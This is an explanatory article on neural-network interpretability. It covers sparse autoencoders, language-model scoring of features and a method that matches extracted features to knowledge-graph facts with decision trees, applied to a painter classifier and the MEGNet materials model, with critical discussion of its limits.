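# Measuring the interpretability of neural network features by matching them to recorded knowledge

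## Extracted features and why their meaning has to be checked

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Much of this work consists of extracting features. A feature is a single number, computed from the network's internal activity, that may stand for one concept, such as "text in Arabic script" or "a dog in the picture". Extraction methods don't label the features, so researchers have to check what each one stands for, and whether it stands for anything a person would recognise. One way is to compare features with recorded knowledge. In *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning* (2025), d'Aquin and Klochko proposed scoring a feature by how well facts from a database predict when it is active. Other researchers have tried similar comparisons with labelled photographs, the lexical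 database WordNet, and records of proteins and genes.

### From neurons to features

A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers of units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer of 512 neurons therefore turns each input into a list of 512 activations. Language models process text as tokens (words or parts of words), and the layer produces a separate list for each token.

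Some neurons in such a layer can be interpreted by looking at which inputs activate them, but this fails for many others because they respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the study's own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

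The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts. The two activations give a point in the plane, allowing negative values for simplicity, and each concept is assigned an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. The reading for a concept is the point's projection onto that concept's arrow, passed through ReLU. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1. If only the second is present, the projection onto the first arrow is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The readings are therefore exact when one concept is present, but when two occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Most concepts are absent from most inputs, so this interference is rare enough for a network to tolerate, but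 each neuron then helps represent several concepts.

Superposition may not be the only cause of neurons with mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found such neurons. They explain this with a toy case that has one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces this error, so it favours the mixed neuron.

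A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the first network's activations in order to undo the mixing. It is the usual form of a technique called dictionary learning. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these networks, give the standard design in three equations, for the encoder, the decoder and the loss:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

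$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here *x* is the list of activations that the original network produces on one input. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset and applies ReLU. The result, *h*, is a longer list, and each number in it is the activation of one feature. Each feature also has a column in the matrix *W_D*, which is a direction in the space of neuron activations. The decoder approximates *x* by multiplying each direction by its feature's activation and adding the results.

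The loss is the quantity that training minimizes. The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sum of all feature activations times a constant λ, so every active feature increases the loss and most features end up at zero on any given input. Designers also fix the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise, very small feature activations combined with very long columns would rebuild *x* just as well, and the second term would have no effect.

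An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation lists from a layer of 512 neurons, extracting dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. SAEs never rebuild the activations perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that their SAEs did not explain between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations of a language model with 70 million parameters.

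Neither term of the loss refers to concepts. Researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful, and many are, but training does not test this, and there is no set of known correct features to compare them with. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited size could in theory rebuild every input perfectly with a single active feature. It could do this by giving each input its own feature, which would score perfectly on both reconstruction accuracy and sparsity but explain nothing.

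### Reading features by hand

Researchers usually check what a feature means by listing the inputs on which it is most active, often next to some on which it is least active, and trying to name what the first group has in common. d'Aquin and Klochko begin by criticizing this method as manual and subjective.

Reading only the strongest examples can also make a feature look cleaner than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with mixed meanings look clean in their strongest examples, and that the mixture appears at weaker activations. They therefore divided the range of each feature's activations into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One team member then scored features and neurons against a rubric without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a guess about it. The median feature interval scored 12,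 on a scale where the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. This is good evidence that SAE features are easier to understand than neurons, and Marks and colleagues found the same ordering with crowdworkers. But the scoring, which Bricken and colleagues call "labor intensive", covered 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, while the dictionary under study had 4,096 features.

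People also disagree with one another. Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, asked four expert users to rate how closely written descriptions fitted the features of two language models. Agreement between the raters was 0.64 for one model and 0.57 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team counts this as substantial agreement, which is fair for ratings of this kind, but the results could still depend a good deal on who does the rating.

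### Language models as explainers and judges

A language model is the common substitute for the human reader. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the older model GPT-2 and then score the explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the same procedure to SAE features. A language model receives passages on which the feature is active and describes what they share. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the feature's auto-interpretability score.

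This version, known as simulation, is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. Cheaper variants use yes-or-no questions, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the two main ones. In detection, the language model judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the feature is active on a particular highlighted token.

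In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write descriptions of features, and each tests the other's descriptions. The model writing a description receives up to ten of the feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The model testing it then has to separate up to 50 active examples from 50 inactive ones, which come from a different set of articles. A harder round uses inactive examples on which a similar feature fires, and a vague description that passed the first round may well fail this one.

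A feature may score low because it has no clear meaning or because the explainer missed its meaning. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), human annotators got better at telling which of two texts activates a feature when they received descriptions from a specially trained explainer, although the features had not changed. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the size of such effects on two language models. When they swapped one explainer for another, stable differences between features accounted for only 57 percent of the variance in simulation scores on one model and 44 percent on the other. The random choice of example passages had an even larger effect, accounting for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores on the smaller model, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7 percent. A researcher who picked the ten best features using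 one draw of examples would pick a largely different ten using another draw.

Some of these scores track human judgement. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a user study in which a caption-based auto-interpretability score reflected how good people found the explanations, while the standard interpretability metrics agreed neither with that score nor with one another. However, in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that on some public test sets a rule that never reads the explanation can outperform the language model that does.

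Two groups tried to get around the problem in 2025. One of them, Paulo and Belrose of the research organisation EleutherAI, dropped the explanation. In their test, a judge sees five passages and has to pick out the only one that does not activate the feature. People were right 65 percent of the time across 56 features, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and the scores of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed closely with the human scores (a rank correlation of 0.85). Paulo and Belrose dropped the explanation partly because a person may grasp what examples have in common without being able to put it into a sentence.

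Mercorio and colleagues still used explanations but made fewer calls to a language model. Their SFAL score checks whether features with similar descriptions also tend to be active together. Its correlation with human ratings was higher than fuzzing's on the features of Google's Gemma model (0.66 against 0.47 at best) and slightly lower on those of Meta's Llama (0.56 against 0.59).

An intruder test can show that a feature's examples belong together, but it doesn't name the feature. A chemist or biologist who wants to know what a network has learned needs an answer in their field's terms, from a source that doesn't depend on how well another network writes descriptions.

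### Knowledge graphs and ontologies

A short program can check the meaning of a few features. Arabic script, for example, occupies known blocks of Unicode, so a program can decide whether a token belongs to it. Bricken and colleagues used this to test one feature. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. In a sample of Arabic text, however, the feature was not active on the prefix "al-" (the definite article), where another feature was active instead. The correlation between the feature and the program was 0.74. This test is far more exact than reading examples, but it only works for concepts that a short program can recognise. The team mentions text about fantasy games as a concept for which no simple rule exists.

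Recorded knowledge can fill part of that gap. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network whose nodes are entities and whose edges are the relations between them, according to the definition in d'Amato (2025), in *LP and Explanations on KG*. Each fact is a triple of entity, property and value, for example:

(Claude Monet, birthPlace, Paris)

DBpedia, a public knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, holds many such triples. Suppose a network classifies biographies of painters, and each painter has a DBpedia entry that lists a birthplace, a movement, a date of death and so on. One can then check whether a feature is active mainly on biographies of painters born in Paris. d'Aquin and Klochko automate this search with decision trees.

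An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, the most important of which is "is a kind of". For example, a pig is a kind of mammal and a mammal is a kind of animal, so a program can infer that a photograph labeled "pig" also shows a mammal and an animal, even if nobody added those labels. This is useful because a feature may match a concept at any level of the chain, and interpreting it correctly requires knowing whether it stands for pigs or for mammals in general. Knowledge graphs, ontologies and annotated databases all count as knowledge bases here because they record, independently of the network, which inputs have which properties.

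### Comparing two lists

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that 19 existing methods for evaluating explanations follow the same procedure. Each method lists the feature's activation on a set of inputs, lists whether the explanation's concept is present in each input, and computes how well the two lists agree. In simulation, the second list is a language model's predictions, and agreement is measured by correlation. If the second list comes from a knowledge base, the result is a match score.

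Many measures of agreement need yes-or-no values in both lists. Feature activations are continuous, so researchers choose a threshold and count, say, the top 5 percent as active. Every input then falls into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP): the feature is active and the concept is present
- false positives (FP): the concept is present but the feature is silent
- false negatives (FN): the feature is active but the concept is absent
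- true negatives (TN): the feature is silent and the concept is absent

These definitions follow Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the concept as a prediction of the feature's behaviour. The common metrics are then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of inputs on which the two lists agree
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of inputs with the concept on which the feature is active
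- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of inputs activating the feature that contain the concept
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the number of inputs with both, divided by the number with at least one

Other papers treat the feature as a detector of the concept. This swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall, but does not change accuracy, F1 or IoU. The 81 percent for the Arabic feature is recall under the convention used here and precision under the other.

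Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets neuron" is active only on the first three. The table compares four possible labels for it. The paper gives the values for precision, recall and IoU, and the other two columns follow from the formulas.

| Label | Pictures with the concept | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
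|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

"Animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision is the same for "dog", "cat" and "pet". A label that is too broad can therefore look perfect if a researcher reports only recall, as can one that is too narrow if they report only precision. F1 and IoU penalise both mistakes. They always rank labels in the same order, since F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so researchers choose between them out of habit.

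Accuracy also identifies the right label here, but only because the neuron is active on half of the pictures. SAE features are active on very few inputs by design. If a feature is active on 10 images out of 10,000 and a concept is present in 10 different images, the IoU is 0, as it should be. But the accuracy is 99.8 percent, because the feature is inactive and the concept absent on 9,980 images. Accuracy becomes informative again on a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive inputs, where always guessing the same answer is right 50 percent of the time.

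## Scoring a feature with a knowledge graph and a decision tree

The metrics in the "pets neuron" example compare four labels that somebody has already proposed. For a real feature, nobody knows in advance which labels to try, and a graph like DBpedia has a very large number of properties and values. d'Aquin and Klochko search among them automatically. They assume that interpreting a feature means relating it to what people in the field already know. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) similarly defines interpretability as the ability to explain a network to a person in terms drawn from knowledge of the task.

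At a workshop in Seoul in November 2025, d'Aquin and Klochko presented a method for scoring how well a feature matches a knowledge graph. For each feature, they train a decision tree, a small and readable classifier, to predict from the graph whether the feature's activation is high or low. The tree's accuracy is the match score. If it is high, the graph's vocabulary is enough to describe the feature, and the tree serves as an approximate definition.

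### The procedure

The procedure needs a trained network, a set of inputs and a knowledge graph with an entry for each input. It scores one feature at a time. A program first ranks all inputs by the feature's activation and keeps the 20 highest and the 20 lowest as two classes, "high" and "low".

It then looks up each input's entity in the graph and collects property values up to two hops away. The first hop gives facts about the entity itself, such as Monet's birthplace, and the second adds facts about the things it is connected to. If the graph contains (Claude Monet, birthPlace, Paris) and (Paris, country, France), Monet gets the attribute birthPlace:country = France. The tree can therefore use "born in France" even if the painters' own entries list only cities.

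The next step turns these facts into a table of numbers. The program drops any property that is missing for more than half of the 40 inputs. Each value of a categorical property becomes a column of its own, with 1 for inputs that have the value and 0 for the rest. If an entity has several values for a numerical property, the program takes their mean. It fills all remaining gaps with 0. Three invented painters show the result:

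| Painter | Class | Movement in the graph | Socialist realism | Impressionism | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | socialist realism | 1 | 0 | 1912 |
| B | low | impressionism | 0 | 1 | 1850 |
| C | high | not recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 (not recorded) |

The last step trains the decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one column with a threshold (for example, "year of birth ≤ 1880") and sends the input down one of two branches. After the last test, the input reaches a leaf, and the tree predicts whichever class was more common among the training inputs that ended there. d'Aquin and Klochko limit the tree's depth, the largest number of tests any input can go through, and otherwise use the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard Python library.

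By default, scikit-learn chooses the test that leaves the two groups as unmixed as possible. It measures mixing with the Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of high inputs in a group. At the start, with 20 high and 20 low inputs, the impurity is 0.5. Suppose that 16 of the high painters and none of the low ones have a 1 in the socialist realism column. Testing that column produces a group of 16 with impurity 0 and a group of 24 (4 high, 20 low) with impurity 0.28. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.17. If no other column and threshold gives a lower average, this becomes the top test, and the algorithm repeats the search within each group. A tree that stopped here would classify 36 of the 40 painters correctly, for a match score of 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for always guessing "high".

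### Neurons, self-organizing maps and sparse autoencoders

The procedure works for any number that a program can compute from a network's activity. d'Aquin and Klochko compare three sources of such numbers.

The baseline is the network's own neurons. A single neuron could stand for a concept if the network is large and its task simple. The method needs one list of activations per input, but language models produce one per token. For the painter model, d'Aquin and Klochko use only the list for a special marker at the start of each text, the same list the model uses to classify the text.

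Self-organizing maps (SOMs) are a clustering method. A SOM is a grid of units, and each unit stores a list of weights as long as the activation lists it receives, so that it can act as a prototype for a group of similar inputs. During training, an algorithm takes one activation list *X* at a time and finds the unit whose weights are most similar to it, called the best matching unit (BMU). It then moves the weights *W_i* of every unit *i* towards *X*:

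$$W_i' = W_i + \theta(\mathrm{BMU}, i, r)\cdot\alpha\cdot(X - W_i)$$

Here α is the learning rate, and θ is 1 for the best matching unit and smaller for units further away on the grid, depending on the radius *r*. Both α and *r* shrink during training. d'Aquin and Klochko start with α = 0.005 and a radius of 4, so the best matching unit at first moves 0.5 percent of the way towards *X*. If θ falls linearly to zero at distance *r*, a unit two steps away moves 0.25 percent of the way. Because neighbours move together, similar inputs end up with best matching units close together on the grid.

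Each layer of the painter model gets a 5-by-5 grid of units, or 25 features. A unit's activation is the cosine distance between its weights and the input, which compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. The best match therefore has the lowest value. Swapping "high" and "low" would not change a tree's accuracy, but it would reverse the definition, so a reader has to know that a low activation means a close match.

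The third source is a sparse autoencoder, with a hidden layer three times as long as the list of activations it rebuilds. It differs from the usual ReLU design in two respects. The hidden units use the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and the loss has a different sparsity term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - \hat{X}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \hat\rho_j)$$

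$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \hat\rho_j) = \rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss uses it to compare a target activation ρ of 0.001 with each hidden unit's activation ρ̂. In the textbook version, which Bunescu gives in lecture slides on autoencoders, ρ̂ is the unit's average activation over many inputs. The penalty is 0 when the average equals the target, about 0.10 when the average is 0.1, and about 0.69 when it is 0.5, the value a sigmoid gives for an input of zero.

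The penalty alone lets a unit meet this target either by being fully active on one input in a thousand, as researchers want, or by having an activation of 0.001 on every input. Sigmoid units suit the ranking step, though. In a ReLU autoencoder, a unit's activation is exactly 0 on most inputs, so the "20 lowest" would be chosen arbitrarily from the many inputs tied at 0.

### Painters of socialist realism

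d'Aquin and Klochko illustrate the method on DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model. They added a classification layer and trained the whole model on painters' biographies from DBpedia, to predict whether at least one major museum exhibits the painter's work. Since the biographies come from DBpedia, each one already belongs to an entity in the graph. The trees have a maximum depth of 3.

One tree describes a SOM unit from the fourth of DistilBERT's six layers. It mainly picks out painters of socialist realism. For the remaining painters, the tree then tests the period (19th century, living people) and the place (Romania). Its accuracy is 92.5 percent (37 of 40).

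One example is a Soviet painter whose DBpedia entry lists socialist realism. DistilBERT processes the biography, and the SOM unit reduces the layer's activations to one number. If this number is among the 20 that count as high, the painter's class in the table is "high". The tree uses neither the biography nor the activations. Because the socialist realism column contains a 1, the tree sends the painter down the branch for that movement and predicts a high activation, which is correct if the painter's class is "high".

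If nobody had recorded the movement in DBpedia, the biography and the activation would be the same, but the column would contain a 0 and the tree would send the painter down the other branch. The tests on period and place there might still lead to the right answer, though for reasons that have little to do with socialist realism.

Another tree, for a SOM unit in the last layer, mainly separates Italian male painters from Spanish painters and adds details of religion, region and time. It classifies 38 of 40 painters correctly, or 95 percent.

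d'Aquin and Klochko chose both examples as illustrations. They report that accuracy varied between features and give no average for the painter model. Judging by the percentages, they also seem to have scored each tree on the same 40 inputs they built it from, and a tree can fit so few inputs partly by luck. Still, the examples show the method's main advantage over a language model's written description, which is that anyone can check each test against the graph.

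### From clusters to features

The method goes back to a program that explained groups of people and books. Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta (2014), in *Dedalo*, looked for what the members of a cluster have in common by searching linked data, the network of public datasets whose entries point to one another. An explanation in Dedalo is a chain of properties with a value at the end. The program scores it by weighted relative accuracy:

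$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = \frac{n}{N}\left(\frac{k}{n} - \frac{c}{N}\right)$$

*N* is the number of items, *c* the size of the cluster, *n* the number of items that fit the explanation, and *k* the number of those in the cluster. The bracket measures how much more common cluster members are among the fitting items than in the whole dataset, and the factor in front gives more weight to explanations that many items fit.

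In one test, the team grouped 92 researchers at their institute by co-authorship. An expert described one cluster of 22 people as those working on the Semantic Web. An explanation that fitted this cluster exactly would score 18.2 percent. Dedalo first found that the members shared the topic tag "Semantic Web", which scored 7.6 percent. By following longer chains, it then found an explanation that scored 12.8 percent: they had worked on projects whose principal investigator was also a member of a project called SmartProducts. Tiddi and colleagues present this as the better explanation, one that only an insider could have given, but the expert's own description matched the shorter one. Searching longer chains produces more candidates, so it can find an explanation that is a closer statistical fit but a worse definition.

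d'Aquin later applied the idea to neural networks. Nikolov and d'Aquin (2020), in *Uncovering Semantic Bias in Neural Network Models Using a Knowledge Graph*, extracted rules of the form "if A and B" from graph properties to describe the systematic preferences of text classifiers. One network, for example, appeared to use a painter's country of origin or artistic movement to predict whether major museums showed their work. These rules described the network's behaviour and did not locate any concept inside it.

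d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, looked inside. The network was a smaller one than DistilBERT, with the same museum task and an accuracy of 72.6 percent. d'Aquin trained a map of 15 by 15 units on each layer and recorded how often each unit was the best match, first for all painters and then for those with a given property in DBpedia, such as French nationality. If the layer represents the concept, the two patterns should differ.

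To choose a measure of the difference, d'Aquin assumed that the two classes the network was trained to separate should stand out more in layers closer to the output. Of the four measures tested, only relative entropy (also called KL divergence) rose consistently for both classes, with values from 0.039 to 0.52. One of the rejected measures, the F1 between a concept and the map unit that fitted it best, was a match score in the sense used here.

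Painters from Florence stood out in the last layer before the output, so the network may have used this property in its decision. Painters from Antwerp and New York City stood out in the first layer, probably because their biographies use a distinctive vocabulary. Many of the most strongly represented categories concerned places or personal attributes, such as "American Women Painters", rather than the kind of work a painter made.

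Comparisons between concepts of different sizes are less reliable than comparisons between layers, because small groups get high values even when they are random. If all painters were spread evenly over the 225 units, any group of 30, the smallest category size d'Aquin included, would have a relative entropy of at least ln(225/30), or about 2.0.

The 2023 method also needs a list of concepts to look for. The 2025 method instead starts with a feature and uses the tree to find the concept. *Inducing a Decision Tree with Discriminative Paths to Classify Entities*, by Vandewiele, Steenwinckel and colleagues, had already used decision trees to sort the entities of a knowledge graph into classes. d'Aquin and Klochko used them to predict a feature's activation.

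### Linking inputs to entities

The method's main restriction is that every input must have an entity. This suits scientific data, where each material or protein usually has an identifier in a database. d'Aquin (2025) also has scientific use in mind, arguing in *On the role of knowledge graphs in AI-based scientific discovery* that knowledge graphs should become a "knowledge-level interface" to the neural networks that scientists use. The method is harder to apply to ordinary text, because a paragraph may mention ten entities or none, and many features of language models respond to single tokens that correspond to no entity, such as the Arabic prefix "al-".

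Even when the link exists, the graph describes the painter, while the network receives only the biography. A feature that responds to short biographies would have no matching property in DBpedia. But if biographies of Romanian painters happened to be short, the tree could score well by testing for Romania, and its definition of the feature would be wrong.

### Gaps in the graph

Filling gaps with 0 treats "unknown" as "no". This matters because knowledge graphs are incomplete by design. *The Missing Path*, a study of this problem, explains that their format allows items in a collection to share some attributes without sharing all of them. In a numerical property, the 0 is treated as a real value, so a painter whose year of birth is unknown counts as born before 1850. A gap is sometimes informative, since a painter with no date of death is often alive, but the table doesn't distinguish such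 a gap from an editor's omission.

Random gaps in a knowledge graph would mostly just lower the score, but uneven gaps can also produce false explanations. In *Explaining Data Patterns using Knowledge from the Web of Data*, Tiddi (2016) used Dedalo to find out why the Open University's Health and Social Care faculty was more popular around Manchester than elsewhere in the United Kingdom. Its best explanation was that the place lies in the Northern Hemisphere. This is true of the whole country, but DBpedia's information about places was incomplete, and the gaps happened to line up with the Manchester cluster. *Quantifying the Bias in Data Links* (2014), by the Dedalo team, had already proposed measuring such unevenness by comparing a dataset with another one linked to it.

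The rule for dropping properties can also remove useful ones. Suppose all 20 high inputs have a property and none of the low inputs do. The property is then missing for exactly half of the 40 inputs and stays in the table. If one of the 20 entries lacks it, the property is missing for 21 inputs and the program removes it, although it would still classify 39 of the 40 correctly. Properties that apply to only one kind of thing are the most likely to be removed this way, and they are often the most useful for a definition.

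d'Aquin and Klochko point out that a low score may mean either that the extraction method failed or that the graph is incomplete. They suggest that low scores could be the most valuable results, because they may show where a field's recorded knowledge needs additions.

### Extremes and depth

Training the tree on only the strongest and weakest activations gives it a clear contrast to learn but leaves out nearly all of the data. Forty painters would be less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 23,800 in the 2023 dataset. A tree built from the extremes cannot detect the mixed meanings that Bricken and colleagues found at weaker activations.

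Always using the top 20 inputs also affects rare and common concepts differently. If only eight painters in the dataset belong to a movement, a feature that detects the movement perfectly still has 12 other painters among its top 20. A test for the movement would then be right for 28 of the 40 inputs, or 70 percent. If 2,000 painters belong to it, the top 20 provide little evidence of how the feature behaves on the rest.

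The definition also depends on the low group. In the tree that separates Italian from Spanish painters, the high and low groups are each recognisable, and the tree describes the difference between them. It does not show that the feature separates Italian painters from French or Dutch ones. Replacing the 20 lowest inputs with 20 random ones would test that, and could produce quite a different tree.

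A deeper tree can match the feature more accurately, but its definition is harder to read. A tree of depth 1 has a single test, such as "socialist realism or not", so its definition fits in a few words. A tree of depth 3 can have seven tests and eight leaves. Its definition is a list of alternatives, each with up to three conditions, and some alternatives may apply to only two or three painters. The reference to Romania in the socialist realism tree could be part of what the feature responds to, or an accident of the sample. At depth 5, the largest d'Aquin and Klochko tried in their later test on a materials model, a tree can have 32 leaves for 40 inputs, so it could come close to giving each input its own leaf.

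## The test on a materials model, and what chance alone would score

D'Aquin and Klochko used the painter model as an illustration. Their main experiment applies the procedure to MEGNet, a neural network that predicts a physical property of crystals from their atomic structure. Linking inputs to entities is easy here because every crystal has an identifier in a public database. Among the best features, a tree with a single test classifies between 74 and 87 percent of the inputs correctly on average, depending on the layer and the extraction method. But a tree that can choose among many properties will also do fairly well on a feature unrelated to any of them, and the paper doesn't report how well.

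### MEGNet and its knowledge graph

*Graph Networks as a Universal Machine Learning Framework for Molecules and Crystals* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network. d'Aquin and Klochko use a pre-trained version that predicts formation energy, the change in energy when a material forms from its elements in their reference states. Sodium chloride, for example, releases about 2.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom when it forms from sodium metal and chlorine gas. The original network's average error on crystals was 0.028 eV per atom.

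For a crystal, MEGNet receives only the atomic number of each atom and the distances between atoms. It treats atoms that are less than 4 ångströms apart as bonded. It then keeps one list of numbers for each atom (*v*), one for each bond (*e*) and one for the material as a whole (*u*), called the global state. Each block of the network updates the bonds first, then the atoms and finally the global state:

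$$e_k' = \phi_e(v_{s} \oplus v_{r} \oplus e_k \oplus u)$$

$$v_i' = \phi_v(\bar e_i' \oplus v_i \oplus u)$$

$$u' = \phi_u(\bar e' \oplus \bar v' \oplus u)$$

The symbol ⊕ means joining lists end to end, each φ is a small neural network, and a bar means an average. A bond's new list depends on the two atoms it connects (*s* and *r*), an atom's new list depends on the average of its bonds, and the global state depends on the averages over all bonds and all atoms. After three blocks, an output stage combines all of these into one predicted energy.

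d'Aquin and Klochko ran close to 70,000 materials through the network and recorded activations in seven layers. Where a layer produces several lists per material, such as one for each atom, they averaged them. They then trained self-organizing maps and sparse autoencoders on these activations, with the same settings as for the painters.

The knowledge graph was still being built in a related project. It combines several sources, including the Materials Project, a public database of computed material properties, and Mendeleev, a software library with data on the chemical elements. A material's own entry gives facts such as its formula and number of atoms, and links to the elements it contains. The second hop leads to facts about those elements, such as their electronegativity. Since a material usually contains several elements, the program averages their values. For example, the electron affinity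 is 0.55 eV for sodium and 3.61 eV for chlorine, so sodium chloride gets 2.08 eV. The graph links a material to each element only once, so two titanium oxides with different proportions of oxygen get the same average for every property of their elements.

### Scores by layer

For each feature, d'Aquin and Klochko again took the 20 materials with the highest activations and the 20 with the lowest, and trained trees with maximum depths from 1 to 5. They first compared the three kinds of features across all seven layers, using the 175 best trees for each kind. Accuracy was high at depth 1 and rose with depth. Raw activations did worst, especially in shallow trees, while maps and autoencoders did about equally well.

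The rise in scores with tree depth is weak evidence that deeper trees capture more of a feature's meaning. The scores appear to come from the inputs used to train the trees, and on those inputs splitting a leaf can never lower a score.

For trees of depth 1, the paper also gives each layer's average over the 16 best trees of each kind. It calls these figures "precision" in some places and "accuracy" in others, but the method scores trees by accuracy.

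| Layer | Raw activations | Self-organizing map | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, activation | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| Block 2, atom update | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
| Block 2, global state update | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
| Block 3, atom update | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.796 |
| Block 3, global state update | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| Output stage, earlier layer | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.814 |
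| Output stage, later layer | 0.744 | 0.779 | 0.788 |

d'Aquin and Klochko conclude that both extraction methods find features that match the graph better than raw activations do, and that the two perform similarly. The table supports the ranking of raw activations, which come last in every layer. It is less kind to the claim of similarity. Averaged over the layers, maps beat autoencoders by 0.037, and autoencoders beat raw activations by 0.036. If one of these gaps is small, so is the other.

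The autoencoder scores also follow the raw scores closely from layer to layer, with a correlation of 0.92 over the seven layers, compared with 0.57 between maps and raw activations. d'Aquin and Klochko offer a plausible reason. An autoencoder re-encodes the raw activations in a longer list, so it may mostly clean up and separate features that were already there, while each map unit measures something different, the distance to a typical activation list. They add that the autoencoders were harder to train well and might improve with tuning.

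### Electron affinity, number of elements and other matches

A tree of depth 1 uses a single property, so one can count how often each property is used. The paper lists up to three of the most used properties for each layer and kind of feature. Electron affinity is listed in five of the seven layers for raw activations and in three for autoencoders, but in none for maps. The number of elements in the material is listed in four layers for maps and in one for autoencoders. d'Aquin and Klochko also describe the number of sites (atom positions in the crystal's repeating unit) as a common match, especially for maps, but the lists include it only once, for an autoencoder.

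They consider electron affinity, the energy change when a gaseous atom gains an electron, a sensible match because it is intuitively related to formation energy. That may be right, but MEGNet receives atomic numbers, not electron affinities, and learns a list of 16 numbers for each element. Chen and colleagues found that these lists reproduce the pattern of the periodic table, so halogens have similar lists, as do alkali metals. Many properties of elements follow the same pattern, so a feature that responds to halogens will match electron affinity, electronegativity and several others. The tree keeps whichever property fits the 40 materials best, possibly by a margin of one material.

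Some other properties in the lists are stand-ins far removed from the cause. For raw activations, the abundance of the material's elements in the Earth's crust is a top property in four layers. For maps, abundance in seawater appears in two layers. For autoencoders, one top property is the uncertainty of the elements' atomic weights. None of these can affect the energy of a crystal. But oxygen makes up almost half of the crust by mass and silicon more than a quarter, so a high average abundance mostly indicates that a material contains one of the two. The trees are probably using abundance to recognise oxides and silicates. "Contains oxygen" would be a better definition, and a chemist could guess it, but only by correcting the tree's definition.

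*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in this field, recommends that researchers who have several equally good explanations report all of them. This would be easy for a tree of depth 1, because a program could list every property that classifies nearly as many of the 40 materials correctly as the best one does.

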